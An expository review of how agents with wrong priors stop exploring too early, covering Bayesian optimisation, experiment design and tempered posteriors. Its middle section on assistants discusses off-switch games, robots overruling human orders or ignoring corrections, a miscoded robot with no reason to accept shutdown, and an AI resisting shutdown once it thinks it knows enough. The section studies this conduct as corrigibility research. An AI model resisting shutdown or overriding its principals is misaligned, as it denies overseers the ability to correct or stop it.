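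In one test, an optimiser with a wrong prior searched for the minimum of a function. The minimum was near −3, but the optimiser kept measuring near 10 and had not found it after 25 measurements. This is premature satiation, even though the program kept running. Most optimisers run until they have used up their measurement budget, so one that calculates no benefit from exploring uses its remaining measurements on a place it has already measured.

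A length scale $\ell$ that is too short has the opposite effect, because the optimiser's model remains uncertain about gaps between measurements even where the function holds no surprises. The optimiser needs roughly $(1/\ell)^d$ measurements to close every gap in a problem with $d$ settings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. With a length scale of 0.1 and four settings, that is 10,000 measurements. Exploration would eventually end, but few users could afford that many.

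The assumed noise level can also be wrong. Wynne, Briol and Girolami (2020) note in *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* that users often assume normal noise of constant size because the formulas are simple only in that case. If the assumed noise is too high, the model can treat a real bump as noise.

### Why estimating the length scale may not help

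Users seldom know the length scale, so the software usually estimates it from the measurements or averages over a posterior of length scales. In 2014, Wang and de Freitas built a function to show how this can fail. The function took settings from 0 to 1 and had a broad hill of height 2 at 0.1 and a spike of height 4, a tenth as wide, at 0.9. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01.

An optimiser that used expected improvement and averaged over length scales climbed the hill, and its uncertainty estimates became too small. After 60 measurements it had not found the spike unless one landed there by chance. Choosing the most likely length scale instead of averaging made no difference. The spike rises above the top of the hill over only about 2% of the range, but a random search of 60 measurements would land on that part at least once about three times in four.

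Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, traced the problem to the kernel. The correlation between the function's values at two settings depends only on how far apart the settings are, so a typical function drawn from the prior changes at about the same rate everywhere. The model can then estimate that rate from one small region and apply it to the rest, so an optimiser that has measured only gentle slopes predicts that the whole function is gentle.

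Their own example was an almost straight line with one bump, which contained the highest point. The prior favoured short length scales, but most of the posterior moved to length scales well above the true one. In a test with ten random starts, an optimiser that averaged over length scales overestimated them by a factor of about two and stayed at a local peak. This optimiser used a confidence-bound rule like GP-UCB, so the failure isn't limited to expected improvement.

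More measurements may not fix this. Bull showed in 2011 that an optimiser that estimates its length scale as it runs may never converge to the optimum. A narrow peak can lie in any gap between measurements, and the only general protection is to keep exploring until the measurements cover the whole range. Bull also proved that, for functions measured without noise, the optimiser does converge if the user sets suitable upper and lower limits on the length scale.

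Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pointed to a second cause in *Provably Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Estimation*. An optimiser measures mostly where it expects high values, so its data are not a representative sample of the function. As a result, the estimated length scale may not approach the true one as the data grow, even if the function suits the kernel perfectly.

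The optimiser on the hill, like the gambler who never tries the risky arm, lacks only the data that would correct it. A single measurement on the spike would make short length scales likely again. An optimiser with a fixed length scale would still underestimate the uncertainty elsewhere, even after measuring the spike.

### Widening the function class

Some repairs deliberately shorten the length scale so that the model allows for rougher functions. Wang and de Freitas put an upper limit on the length scale and lowered that limit, for example by half, whenever the optimiser took five measurements in a row at settings where the model's variance was already below the noise variance. They treated this as a sign that further measurements would add little information. With this change the optimiser found the spike. The user must still supply a lower limit on the length scale, which requires some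 idea of how narrow a peak could be.

Berkenkamp and colleagues removed that requirement. Their optimiser divides the initial length scale by a factor $g(t)$ that grows with the number of measurements $t$, and it raises its limit on how complex the function may be. Each new class of functions contains the previous one, so the true function stays in the class once it is included. They proved that average regret falls to zero if the class grows without limit but slowly enough.

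The proof splits the loss into two parts. Until the class contains the true function, the optimiser may lose a constant amount in every round. Afterwards, the class keeps growing larger than necessary, and the optimiser explores possibilities that a correct model would have ruled out. With $d$ settings, halving the length scale of the kernel above multiplies the bound on how much there is to learn by $2^d$, which is 2 for one setting, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten.

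Slow growth is also a problem. One schedule that satisfies the proof has $g(t)$ grow like $\log t$. If the initial length scale is ten times too long, this schedule needs about 22,000 measurements to correct it, far more than most users of these methods can make. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore suggested a more flexible schedule, in which the user chooses how much regret to accept and the class grows whenever the optimiser's estimated regret falls below that level.

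In their test on the function with a bump, this optimiser found near-optimal settings almost as quickly as one given the true length scale, but it lost more reward along the way. They also tried a version of Wang and de Freitas's rule with no lower limit. It avoided premature satiation and found good settings, but it shortened the length scale so aggressively that it kept exploring instead of settling on them. This was failed satiation, and its average regret did not fall.

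A more practical test involved tuning four settings of a program that recognises handwritten digits. Every method, including the standard ones, found good settings quickly. The widening optimiser continued to explore and found nothing better. For a problem like this, widening is an unnecessary safeguard, but the user can't tell this beforehand.

Ha and colleagues criticised such methods for exploring too much and proposed mixing in random measurements instead. Their program chooses between a random setting and the optimiser's suggestion, based on which has led to better results so far. To estimate the length scale, it generates a large random sample of settings and gives each the value of its nearest measured neighbour, which reduces the bias from the optimiser's choices. They report better results than earlier methods on artificial and real problems. But their analysis assumes that the function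 is a typical draw from a Gaussian process, which excludes a lone spike on a smooth background. Random measurements can still hit such a spike, but the estimation method doesn't make that more likely.

### Enlarging the confidence band

Another approach keeps the model and widens the band around it. Neiswanger and Ramdas divided each possible function's prior density by its posterior density and kept every function whose ratio stayed below 20. For the true function, this ratio starts at 1 and remains 1 on average, so, like the inverse belief in Liu and Li's proof, it is unlikely to grow large. It has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the band contains the whole true function at all times with at least 95% probability, however bad the prior is.

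The optimiser with this band found the minimum near −3. When the prior was correct, both optimisers found the minimum, but the protection against a wrong prior made this one slower than the standard one. If the function could be arbitrarily rough, the band would be very wide between measurements, so the practical version adds a mild preference for functions that fit the prior, which weakens the guarantee.

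The guarantee also requires the model to describe the noise correctly. In a test where the noise was much larger than the model assumed, the new band also failed to contain the true values. Giving each observation less weight, as a tempered posterior does, fixed the errors in that test.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, studied a model that is slightly wrong everywhere. They assumed that some function in the optimiser's class lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every setting. If the user knows $\varepsilon$, the optimiser can allow for it by measuring at the setting with the largest

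$$\mu(x)+\Big(\beta_t+\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}\Big)\,s(x)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the multiplier that would be enough if the model were correct, and $\lambda$ is the model's noise variance. The extra term grows with $t$ because the errors in all $t$ results could be in the same direction, so they may not cancel as noise does. With $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the term adds one standard deviation to the band in round 100 and ten in round 10,000.

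This adds regret of order $\varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ over $T$ rounds, where $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ measurements could provide. Bogunovic and Krause also showed that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $\varepsilon T$ in general. The average loss per round therefore doesn't fall to zero, unlike in Berkenkamp and colleagues' setting, where the class eventually contains the true function.

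Users rarely know $\varepsilon$, so Bogunovic and Krause designed a second algorithm that doesn't need it. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last. During a phase it measures whichever remaining setting has the widest band, and at the end it discards every setting whose upper edge lies below the highest lower edge. It starts the next phase from the original prior. The algorithm may discard the best setting, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good, and its regret bound matches the first algorithm's apart from logarithmic factors. As Ha and colleagues point out, Bogunovic and Krause ran no experiments, so it is unclear how much the wider bands hurt performance in practice.

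Enlarging the bounds would not help much with Wang and de Freitas's spike. If the optimiser's class contains only functions as smooth as the hill, the closest of them passes about halfway up the spike, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 2. A guarantee of that order is worthless, because an optimiser that stays on top of the hill loses only 2 a round. Although enlarged bounds suit small errors spread over the whole range, a large error in one narrow place needs a wider class or more coverage.

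### When the same model plans and interprets the experiment

An experiment planner usually chooses the measurement with the highest expected information gain, updates its beliefs, and chooses again. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that the planner relies on its model both to choose data and to interpret them. In their example, corrupted readings led a standard planner to search the wrong areas and fail to locate both hidden objects.

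Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested whether a Bayesian adaptive planner can do worse than one that picks its measurements at random. They ran 1,000 simulated studies of 100 measurements each, in which the true relationship was a quadratic curve with randomly drawn coefficients, and scored the fitted model on new points from across the whole range. The adaptive planner learned faster than random sampling when the model was also quadratic, and both reached the same accuracy. When the model was a straight line, the adaptive planner ended with worse predictions than random sampling.

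For example, suppose the truth is $y=x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the planner fits a straight line. Measurements at the ends of the range determine a line most precisely, so the planner measures only there. Its estimate approaches $y=x$, which is too high everywhere between the ends. Random measurements lead instead to $y=x-\tfrac16$, the best line for the range as a whole. The average squared error is 1/30 for the planner's line, six times the 1/180 for the best line. More measurements at the ends only make the planner more certain of its line.

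For a linear model with a known noise level, the expected information gain depends on where the planner measures, not on the results. Sloman and colleagues note that the planner could therefore write out its entire schedule before the study begins. In the example, after 100 measurements starting from a very vague prior, the expected gain from the next one is only about 0.014 bits, whether the truth is a line or a curve. If measurements cost money, the planner would stop at the same point in both cases.

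Sloman and colleagues' planners had no such stopping rule and always took 100 measurements, so their results are evidence of badly chosen data rather than of stopping too early. The harm was greater when the true relationship was further from the model, measured by KL divergence. They found the same pattern in simulated choices between gambles, where the model was not linear and the planner's choices did depend on earlier results.

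One repair was to have the linear model assume ten times the true noise, after which adaptive and random sampling ended with almost the same score. Sloman and colleagues then repeated the test with the measurement schedule from the original noise level. The improvement was nearly identical, so choosing different experiments had contributed almost nothing. The score penalised confident mistakes, and a model that assumes more noise makes vaguer predictions. However, it also draws weaker conclusions from the same data, which loses part of the advantage of planning when the model is nearly right.

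Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, looked more closely at where the error comes from. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best function in the model's class, and $\hat f$ the function that the planner ends up with. The average squared error over the settings where someone will use the predictions is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big]$$

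The first term is the error that no data can remove, and the second comes from settling on the wrong member of the class. In the example with $y=x^2$, these are 1/180 and 5/180, and the third term is zero, as it always is when fitting an unrestricted straight line. With nonlinear models, the third term can be positive if the planner's estimate errs in the same direction as the class, or negative if the two errors partly cancel. Expected information gain doesn't account for this term, or for whether the measurements represent the settings that matter.

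Tang and colleagues' planner multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. The first is larger for measurements that make the sample more representative. The second is larger where the current estimate differs strongly from that of a second model, which they train to fit the data while differing from the first. They tested the planner with wrong models on three tasks: fitting a line to a curve, locating sound sources, and choosing when to take blood samples after a patient receives a drug. It had the lowest prediction error in all three, ahead of random sampling and the standard planner.

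In the sound task, the standard planner's error rose slightly as it collected more data, even though its measurements became more representative. The new planner had the lowest error and the least representative measurements. Representativeness alone therefore doesn't explain the results, and Tang and colleagues suggest that errors cancelled each other out. That can't explain the gain in the curve-fitting task, where the model was a straight line and the third term was zero whatever the planner measured.

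Their method also requires the user to know where predictions will be needed and to choose a weight for each factor. The factors interact, so changing one weight also affects the others, and Tang and colleagues leave open how to set the weights automatically.

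## What if the agent is exploring what people want?

An assistant rarely knows exactly what its user wants. It can treat the user's preferences as unknown, and treat a question or a request for approval as an experiment that might reveal them. It should ask whenever the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the user's time. But it calculates that benefit from its own beliefs about the user, so an assistant that is confidently wrong about them may see no reason to ask.

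### The value of letting someone say no

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied the simplest case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is the person's payoff.

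Without the person's help, the robot can expect the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. A rational person allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so deferring yields $U$ when it is positive and 0 when it isn't. The value of deferring is the difference:

$$D=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This is a value of information, and like any other it is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

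$$D=\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)-\mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are again the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The table compares two robots that both expect the action to be worth 1.

| Standard deviation | Probability that the action is harmful | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 3.5 million | 0.00000001 |

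Suppose $U$ is actually −1 and waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by 0.01. The first robot waits, the person switches it off, and only the 0.01 is lost. The second robot acts at once, and the person loses 1. It has a bad prior, which allows −1 but places it ten standard deviations from the mean. The person's refusal would have been strong evidence of the mistake, but the robot never gives them the chance to refuse. A robot whose prior excluded negative values would put the value of deferring at exactly zero.

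Designers can't solve this by making every robot extremely unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots produced the most value when they were as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave them a stronger incentive to defer but made them less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. This example, also from the off-switch paper, shows that deferring can do harm if the person chooses badly. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, whatever the value of $U$. They then sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones, and for a positive mean the value of deferring falls to

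$$D-\epsilon\,(\mu+2D)$$

The first robot in the table still defers if the person makes a mistake less than about 7% of the time. The second defers only if the person makes a mistake less than about once in 94 million decisions.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, who is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. If her answers were perfectly reliable, asking her first would be worth 0.5 more on average than booking without asking. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob calculates that he does better to book without asking.

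The theorem that free information never lowers expected payoff still holds here, because it applies to an agent that can use the information however it likes. Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice if he could then ignore her. But if her answers are misleading 2% of the time, he would book the hotel even after she said no, so he would gain nothing by listening either.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer if Rob's prior is reasonable, but points out that the off-switch approach was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, they must get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves open how the result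 depends on the prior.

### Assistants that calculate whether to ask

Researchers now use similar calculations to decide when language-model assistants should ask questions. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible answers, revises the probabilities and works out how much better its final choice would be. It asks the question whose gain most exceeds the burden on the user, and acts if no question's gain exceeds its burden.

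Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, this takes account of what is at stake. In the tests, guessing an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease correctly earned 10. A question that raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% is therefore worth 0.1 points in the first task and 1 point in the second. Across tasks that also included choosing flights and shopping online, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

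In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also count what the assistant can learn by acting. If a user can easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant may do better to answer first and wait for the correction. On household planning tasks, their assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when set to reason for longer.

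Language models played the users in these household tests, and average scores give little information about the rare cases in which an assistant is confidently wrong. In both methods, the language model supplies the hypotheses about what the user wants. If it omits the right one, every simulated answer comes from a user who wants something else, so a question that would expose the omission can look worthless. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant can add hypotheses after each message from the user, but this helps only if the user gets a chance to object.

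### Missing preferences

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot with an incomplete list of the things a person might care about. In each round, the person ordered one of ten actions. An action's value was a weighted sum of ten features, and only the person knew the weights. The person usually ordered a good action but sometimes made a mistake. The robot estimated the weights from all the orders so far and took the action that looked best, even if the person had ordered another.

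When the robot knew all ten features, it did better than one that always obeyed, because it learned to overrule the person's mistakes. But it disobeyed too often if some features were missing, and could then do worse than the obedient robot. For example, if it knew only one feature, only the actions with the most and the least of that feature could ever look best, so it would treat an order for any of the other eight actions as a mistake.

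Superfluous features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, but it still eventually gained as much as possible from its independence. With features missing, the robot misread its data. These failures did not come from a lack of data, because the robot received an order in every round without having to give anything up for it.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a way to check whether its list of features was complete. It obeys for the first ten rounds and tests whether, for each order, some set of weights would make that order the best choice. Such weights should nearly always exist if the robot has enough features, so if they often don't, the robot concludes that features are missing and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they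 weren't.

The check can't detect every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one because it records both under the same name. The person always orders the good action, so the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the check. It then starts choosing for itself and takes the bad action every time.

Carey's main example is a programming error. A safe plan is worth 1 to the person, and a risky plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky plan at 54 when the plan is worth −50. This robot prefers the risky plan in both cases, so nothing the person tells it about the plan's value can change its choice, and a warning that the plan is bad strengthens its preference.

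Such a robot has no reason to obey a shutdown command. It causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average, which is more than the person's maximum possible gain of 2. If engineers instead hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can order the safe plan, switch off any robot that starts the risky one, and gain 0.9 on average. This protection fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the off switch.

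Carey also considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes every robot shut down, including the ones that work properly. A reward equal to what the robot expects to get otherwise is unreliable, because the robot avoids the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit. The 10% error rate and the loss of 50 are invented, so the example doesn't show how common such failures would be. But it shows that the off-switch theorem gives no protection when the robot's model is wrong, which is when people most need the switch. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify on its own.

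### Corrections that fit no hypothesis

A robot can also ask how well its best explanation accounts for what a person does. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, start from a common model of human behaviour:

$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\,C_\theta(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the movement the person demonstrates, and $C_\theta(x)$ is its cost under preferences $\theta$. The number $\beta$ measures how closely the person's behaviour follows those preferences. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this robot estimates it together with $\theta$. If the behaviour looks almost random under every $\theta$, the estimates of $\beta$ are all low, which suggests that the true preference is missing from the hypothesis class.

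In the first study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses covered efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they kept the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no hypothesis about, the robot ended with low confidence in all its hypotheses.

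The method sometimes failed when the person started from a different position. Some of the movements that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from them that the person cared about the laptop.

In another study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When a correction concerned something outside the robot's hypotheses, the new method had significantly lower regret than a standard method that learned from every push. It didn't discover the missing preference, but it stopped the robot from learning a false one. The two methods did about equally well when the robot had the right hypothesis.

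The robot must still decide what to do about a correction it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could either stop and ask or ignore the correction. Ignoring it makes sense if someone bumped the arm by accident. But a robot that ignores every correction it can't explain would resist correction most when its model is most wrong, whereas Milli and colleagues' robot obeys in that situation.

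The two remedies also conflict. Adding features makes the hypothesis class less likely to be missing a preference, but it makes the class larger, and so more likely to contain some false explanation for whatever the person does. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the error would then take more data, and more varied data.

### Does a fully updated agent still defer?

So far, the robot's only way to learn about $U$ has been to let the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If it could learn $U$ perfectly this way, it would expect to do as well as if it deferred to a perfectly rational person, and better than if it deferred to someone who makes mistakes. Once it had learned everything it could, it would have no reason to defer. Critics call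 this the problem of fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips but doesn't know which colour they prefer. When people try to switch it off, it finds out their favourite colour and then makes the paperclips. The AI is uncertain and values information, but its hypothesis class doesn't include the possibility that nobody wants the paperclips.

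The same article includes a reply from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. He argues that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior gave every better goal zero probability. If the prior includes people's true preferences, an AI that has learned them will do what people want, and it matters much less whether it defers. He adds that even if the prior excludes their true preferences, people would do very well under an AI whose goal gave them 99.9% of the best possible payoff.

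Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation MIRI raised the problem, replies that an AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops learning. It reaches satiation and stops when "information value has dropped below cost of information". Yudkowsky expects that with any learning rule people now know how to write, the AI's goal at that point would be far from human values. The AI could also resist being switched off now because it foresees that it will later know enough to act alone.

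The article concludes that Yudkowsky and Russell disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The results on misspecified models support Yudkowsky, since more data can make an agent surer of a false hypothesis. They also weaken Russell's 99.9% argument, because learning favours the hypothesis that best predicts what people do, and acting on it could still give those people a very low payoff. But the results don't establish Yudkowsky's view that every workable prior will end up far from human values.

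Defenders of the approach can also reply that full updating may be a long way off, and that an agent with much left to learn will defer in the meantime. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives one reason some uncertainty might last. If an action is ideal for two different goals, the robot can't be certain which goal a person has just from seeing them take it. Someone who wants tea and someone who wants coffee both start by boiling water. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask which drink they want, but not a reason to accept being switched off, unless it also thinks making a drink might be a mistake.

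Some researchers therefore look for ways to make an AI accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for an agent that has incomplete preferences and is neutral between a shorter and a longer run. Such an agent could be certain of its goal and still have no reason to resist shutdown.

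## Do tempered posteriors solve the problem?

Several of the agents described so far became certain of something false after only a few observations. A tempered posterior slows this down by giving each observation less weight, so an unlucky or overconfident agent has more time to explore. But it usually only delays the wrong conclusion, because the data still favour the same hypothesis.

### Making each observation count for less

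To get a tempered posterior, the agent raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

$$P_\alpha(h\mid o_{1:n})\propto P(h)\,P(o_{1:n}\mid h)^{\alpha}$$

The tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior at $\alpha=1$ and the prior at $\alpha=0$, where the agent never learns from data. Statisticians also call it a power posterior, a fractional posterior or an $\alpha$-posterior, and they call $\alpha$ the temperature or the learning rate.

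With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, a success on the risky arm multiplies the odds that it is good by $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, instead of by 3. The agent that considers only payout rates of 75% and 25%, when the true rate is 60%, still becomes practically certain of 75% after 60 successes and 40 failures. Its odds in favour of 75% rise by a factor of about 59,000 instead of 3.5 billion.

If the noise is normal with a known variance $\sigma^2$, tempering is the same as assuming more noise:

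$$\Big[e^{-(y-f)^2/2\sigma^2}\Big]^{\alpha}=e^{-(y-f)^2/2(\sigma^2/\alpha)}$$

The agent treats each measurement $y$ of the unknown value $f$ as if its noise had variance $\sigma^2/\alpha$. If the prior variance of $f$ is $v$, the posterior variance after $n$ measurements is

$$\frac{1}{1/v+\alpha n/\sigma^2}$$

This depends on $n$ only through $\alpha n$, so reaching a given level of certainty takes $1/\alpha$ times as many observations. At $\alpha=0.1$, a thousand measurements give the same certainty as a hundred would without tempering. Sloman and colleagues therefore used a form of tempering when they repaired experiment planners by having the model assume ten times the true noise.

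### Effects on the decision to explore

For an agent that has started exploring, the delay can prevent premature satiation. The gambler who gives the risky arm a 20% chance of being good stops when that belief falls to about 3%, which happens once failures outnumber successes by two. A good arm produces such a run about one time in nine. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and the same stopping point, failures must outnumber successes by four, which happens with a good arm only one time in 81. Tempering also adds about four pulls of each bad arm, and each pull loses 0.25 in expected reward. Over 100 rounds, the gain from tempering makes up for this loss if at least 30% of such arms are good. If the gambler's 20% is correct, tempering lowers the average reward.

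Tempering does not help an agent that never starts exploring. The gambler with a prior of one in a million sees only the safe arm, whose reward is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and remains 1 when raised to any power. The ratio also stays at 1 under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

Tempering can even make an agent stop sooner. A tempered belief stays spread out for longer, which raises the value of information, but each new observation also moves it less, which lowers that value. Suppose an agent that looks one step ahead gives the risky arm a 30% chance of being good. One success would ordinarily raise this to 56% and change its choice of arm, so the pull is worth making. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, a success raises it only to 43%, too little to change the choice. If the agent takes its own tempering into account, it sees no value in the pull and stays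 with the safe arm.

For an agent that counts information gain, the two effects can cancel exactly. With normal noise, one unknown average and a very vague prior, the expected gain from observation $n+1$ is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n+1}{n}\ \text{bits}$$

for every $\alpha$, if the agent tempers the next observation as well as the past ones. After 100 observations this is 0.007 bits. An agent that stops when the expected gain falls below a fixed threshold therefore stops at the same point with or without tempering, although the tempered agent is less certain when it stops.

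Tempering can also help with failed satiation. Fudenberg and colleagues' seller experiments forever if its discount rate is below $6/\sigma^2$. If it plans as though the noise variance were $\sigma^2/\alpha$, the threshold falls to $6\alpha/\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$ and a discount rate of 1, any $\alpha$ below one sixth makes the seller settle on the middle price, where it loses 0.3 on average instead of 1.3. But the seller would also refuse to experiment if one of its two models were true. Starting from even odds, it would then earn 0 forever, when a little experimenting would have led it to a price that earns 1. In this example, tempering cures failed satiation by lowering the value the seller places on information, whether or not the information is worth having.

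### The pricing example again

Thompson sampling doesn't calculate the value of information, so tempering affects it only through the posterior. For the seller with two wrong demand curves, tempering with a fixed $\alpha$ multiplies every log-likelihood ratio by $\alpha$, so the drift $\Delta_p$ in Dai and colleagues' analysis becomes $\alpha\Delta_p$. Since $\alpha$ is positive, the drift at each price keeps its sign. These signs determine whether the seller locks in to one price or keeps switching, so tempering doesn't change which of the two happens.

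In the self-confirming market, where a price of 6 earns 27 and a price of 4 earns 22, the drifts are +2 and −2. Tempering with $\alpha=0.1$ shrinks them to +0.2 and −0.2. The data at each price still support the demand curve that would lead the seller to choose it, so the seller still locks in to one price. Locking in takes longer because a typical round at a price of 4 now multiplies the odds of low demand by about 1.2 instead of 7.

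A seller who starts at even odds still has a one-half chance of locking in at the worse price for any $\alpha$ above zero, because tempering scales the evidence for both curves by the same factor and so keeps the market's symmetry. By the same symmetry, the seller's expected revenue is 24.5 in every round. While a tempered seller is still undecided, it earns less than a seller who has locked in at 6 and more than one who has locked in at 4.

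If the seller doesn't start at even odds, tempering makes its prior matter more. Lucky early results can overturn a mistaken prior, but tempering gives all results less weight, including the lucky ones. A seller who starts out 90% sure of low demand has about a one in four chance of ending up at the better price without tempering, and about one in fifty with $\alpha=0.1$.

| Market and measure | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=0.1$ |
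|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming: chance of locking in at the worse price from even odds | 50% | 50% |
| Self-confirming: the same chance for a seller 90% sure of low demand | about 75% | about 98% |
| Uniform dominance: long-run price | 6 | 6 |
| Self-defeating: share of rounds at each price | half | half |
| Self-defeating: share of rounds in which the seller is over 90% sure of one curve | over half | about 5% |

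In the self-defeating market, the long-run share of each price is a ratio of drifts, so $\alpha$ cancels. The tempered seller still charges each price half the time and still loses 2.5 a round. Tempering does keep its belief fairly close to 50%, which better reflects that the two curves are equally wrong.

### When tempering changes the conclusion

Tempering the posterior can change the conclusion when the ordinary posterior does not settle on the best-fitting of the wrong models. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this failure in simple regression problems.

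In their first example, the true relationship between $x$ and $y$ is a flat line at zero. For each data point they toss a coin. On heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $y$ is pure noise. On tails, both $x$ and $y$ are exactly zero. The model includes polynomials of degree up to 50, among them the flat line, and its only error is the assumption that the noise is equally large everywhere.

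After 100 points, the ordinary posterior gave a wavy curve that predicted poorly, even though the tails points lie exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the tails points, the ordinary posterior did well. The tempered posterior with $\alpha$ at about 0.4 did well on the full data.

This happens because a posterior, as a mixture of hypotheses, can predict better than any one of them. Many wavy curves can agree closely at $x=0$ and disagree elsewhere. Their average then gives a confident forecast at zero and a vague one everywhere else, which matches the real noise. The flat line has the smallest KL divergence of any single hypothesis, but its noise level is the same at every $x$. Bayes' rule therefore favors the wavy curves, because their mixture can approximate a noise pattern that no single hypothesis can express.

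The main experiment used 50 input variables, four of which affected the outcome. When the noise assumption was correct, the ordinary posterior did very well. When half the points were easy points at zero, it put most of its weight on models with far too many variables, and its errors were larger than it implied. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 variables than with 50, so adding hypotheses made the problem worse. Adding them made almost no difference when the noise assumption was correct.

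### How SafeBayes chooses the power

Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\alpha$ with a method called SafeBayes. It tries a range of values and, for each one, goes through the data in order, predicting every observation from those before it. It then picks the value with the smallest total loss:

$$\hat\alpha=\arg\min_\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_{h\sim P_\alpha(\cdot\mid o_{<i})}\big[-\log P(o_i\mid h)\big]$$

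The ordinary Bayesian way to choose a setting like $\alpha$ would average the hypotheses' predictions and then take the logarithm, whereas SafeBayes takes the logarithm for each hypothesis and then averages. Suppose the posterior is evenly split between a hypothesis that gives heads a 90% chance and one that gives it 10%, and the coin lands heads. The averaged prediction is 50%, so the ordinary loss is 1 bit. The separate losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, so the SafeBayes loss is their average, 1.74 bits. SafeBayes therefore does not favor a posterior because its hypotheses predict well only as a group. The two calculations agree if the posterior is concentrated on one hypothesis.

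When Grünwald and van Ommen chose $\alpha$ in the ordinary Bayesian way, they got values close to 1 and no improvement. SafeBayes gave smaller values, and it predicted far better than the ordinary posterior when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when the model was right. It needed about twice as much data in the wrong-model experiment as in the right-model one, which one would expect when half the points carry almost no information.

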